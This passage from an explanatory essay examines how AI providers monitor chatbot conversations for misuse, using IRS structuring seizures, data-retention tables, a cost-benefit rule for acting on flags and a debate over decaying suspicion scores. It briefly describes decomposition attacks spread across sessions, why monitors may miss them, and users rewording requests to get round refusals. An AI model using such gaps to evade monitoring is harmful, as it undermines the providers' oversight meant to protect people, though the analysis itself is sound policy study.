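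This calculation assumes the reviewers don't repeat the monitor's mistakes. A second language model given the same messages may misclassify the same phrases, but a reviewer who learns that the account belongs to a hospital has new evidence, as a bank does when it checks a customer's history.

Another option is to wait before acting on a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. Waiting lets more evidence arrive, but it also gives a real attacker more time.

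### What happened to bank customers

American law lets the government seize money involved in structuring, even if the owner earned it legally. Through civil forfeiture, it can keep the money without convicting anyone. In *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined how the agency had used this power.

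The auditors reviewed a sample of 278 investigations from the early 2010s. In 231 of them (83%), the money came from a legal source and the auditors found no tax violation, according to ABA Banking Journal (2017). Those cases cost the owners $17.1 million. Another 7.5% of the investigations involved legal money and a tax violation, and only 9.4% involved illegal activity or an illegal source.

IRS agents had relied mainly on the pattern of deposits to justify the seizures, and usually interviewed the owners only afterwards. In 54 investigations, the owner gave a realistic explanation or defence, but in 43 of these TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered it. In 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute in return for settling the forfeiture case.

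The auditors looked only at customers whose money the IRS had seized, so the 91% of cases with legal money is not a false-alarm rate. Some of those customers had also committed structuring, which is a crime whatever the source of the money. The head of IRS criminal investigations made this point in reply, as Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reported. But the forfeiture programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and fewer than one seizure in ten served that purpose.

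An AI monitor could make the same mistake by treating signs of evasion as proof of a harmful aim. Someone who rewords a question after a refusal may be trying to get around the chatbot's rules, or may think the chatbot misunderstood the question.

In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in special circumstances. The number of investigations with civil seizures for structuring, which was already falling, dropped from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015.

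Congress put a similar limit into law with the Taxpayer First Act of July 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if somebody structured it to conceal another crime. If the owner asks for a court hearing, the IRS must return the money unless the court finds probable cause, normally within 30 days of the request. The act restricts what the IRS can do to a customer because of a deposit pattern, but structuring is still a crime and banks still look for it in the same way.

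### How long AI providers keep conversations

An AI provider can store every conversation cheaply, since a user who exchanges 10,000 words a day with a chatbot produces only about 20 megabytes of text in a year. Rereading that text costs much more. At the launch price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* gives as $10 per million input tokens, one reading of the year's nearly five million tokens would cost almost $50. A provider would pay less to run its own model and could use a cheaper one, but it would still have reason to prefer summaries and short lists of suspicious messages.

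Privacy promises set tighter limits. The table shows the retention periods in force in late 2026, taken from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the three companies' pages for business customers.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |
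| Claude Fable and Mythos, business customers | 30 days by default | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Gemini apps | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years after human review |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No abuse-monitoring log | Up to 90 days |

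Some services keep data for shorter or longer periods. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours and, according to its *Abuse monitoring*, keeps prompts and answers sent through the Gemini API for 55 days. Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years, without identifying details, if the user lets it train models on them. A court can also override a company's policy. In 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, an obligation that lasted until 26 September.

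Some business customers can avoid some or all of this storage. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications until the version with customer-held storage is ready. Anthropic's real-time filters still check their traffic, and the company can withdraw the arrangement. Google Cloud customers with a master agreement are exempt by default from the logging of flagged prompts, according to Google's documentation.

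If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can give a customer written notice and make a model ineligible for zero retention for that customer. It may then keep the content its classifiers flag and have staff read it. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's retention arrangement.

Data-protection law also limits long-term profiles. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, but sets no fixed number of days. In the EU and Britain, Google gives its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using Gemini conversations to detect abuse. People can object to processing that relies on this basis, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. They can also ask it to correct inaccurate data, though it is unclear what would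 count as correcting a suspicion score.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. On the same day it held that credit agencies could not keep records of a discharged bankruptcy for longer than the public register, which kept them for six months. SCHUFA had kept them for three years. A misuse score that leads directly to a ban has much in common with a credit score, although a provider trying to prevent a serious attack would have a stronger reason to keep its scores than a credit agency does.

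### Matching the response to the evidence

A provider that acts on a flag will sometimes stop an attacker and sometimes harm an innocent user. Let p be the chance that the flag is right, B the harm prevented when it is right, and C the harm done when it is wrong. Acting does more good than harm if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

In the example with a million accounts, there were 111 false flags for every correct one. Acting on the first flag is therefore justified only if stopping one attacker is worth taking the same action against 111 innocent people. After the second review, there are between one and two false flags for every correct one. The right response depends on both how much harm a mistake does and how dangerous the suspected misuse is.

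A closer review does comparatively little harm because the user loses some privacy but can keep working. But a reviewer may read about an illness or a legal dispute. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers open business customers' retained conversations, and it records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. That is still too much access for some banks and law firms, whose rules restrict who may see their clients' information.

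Added checks cause some inconvenience. Mishra and colleagues suggest warnings and extra steps, and Google's staff may ask a cloud customer to explain flagged prompts. Anthropic passes some Fable 5 requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. According to Forrester, it told customers this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. If attackers are as rare as in the example, nearly all of those sessions belong to innocent people. These people still get an answer, so a provider can tolerate many more false alarms here than if it closed their accounts.

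A mistaken refusal does little harm if the user can easily look up the answer, but the harm grows as the monitor's memory gets longer. If a nurse's earlier questions caused refusals in every new conversation, she couldn't use her account for work.

Suspension can cut people off from saved work, and suspending a business may shut down a product that thousands of others use. Google reserves suspension for severe or repeated abuse and for customers who fail to deal with a problem. Customers also need a way to appeal, which can be awkward when the provider has promised not to read their data. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, a customer who wants to show that its activity was legitimate may have to hand over the conversations the system was designed to keep private.

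A mistaken report to the authorities is the hardest error to undo, since the provider has no control over what they do next. American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. In other cases, the structuring seizures are a reason to have a person check the evidence and consider innocent explanations before reporting anyone, because the IRS often did this only after it had taken the money.

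### Should old suspicion fade?

Decay protects people from suspicions they can no longer answer. If more than 99% of a monitor's flags are wrong, as in the example, a permanent list of flagged users is mostly a list of mistakes. Those mistakes also get harder to correct with time. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for two years and its score for seven, so the score could outlast the conversation by up to five years. During that time, a novelist who had once asked about poisons could not show a reviewer that the questions were for a book.

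A review can clear such a person sooner than decay would, as long as the provider removes the flag when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. But reviewers can't look at every score below the threshold, so most users with such scores can only wait for them to decay.

The case against letting suspicion decay is that the passage of time is not evidence of innocence. A patient attacker benefits from decay as much as the novelist does, and Anthropic cites misuse spread over many sessions as its reason for storing business customers' data. Attackers can also usually still use what they have already obtained, even though the suspicion about them may go out of date. Somebody who got half of a dangerous set of instructions last year still has it, which is why Magnet never removes a mark from a user's record.

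The argument for decay is strongest for guesses about what a user wants, and the argument against it is strongest for records of what the chatbot has handed over, so a provider could let its guesses fade and keep the records longer. But the records reveal more about people's private lives than a score does, and innocent users also collect marks against them over the years.

Providers use a simpler compromise and keep flagged conversations longer than ordinary ones. Like Spice, this saves storage, and it avoids keeping a permanent record on most users. But the requests in a decomposition attack look harmless one at a time, so the monitor may not flag them, and the provider would then delete them sooner. The longer retention therefore helps mainly against attackers the monitor has already noticed.
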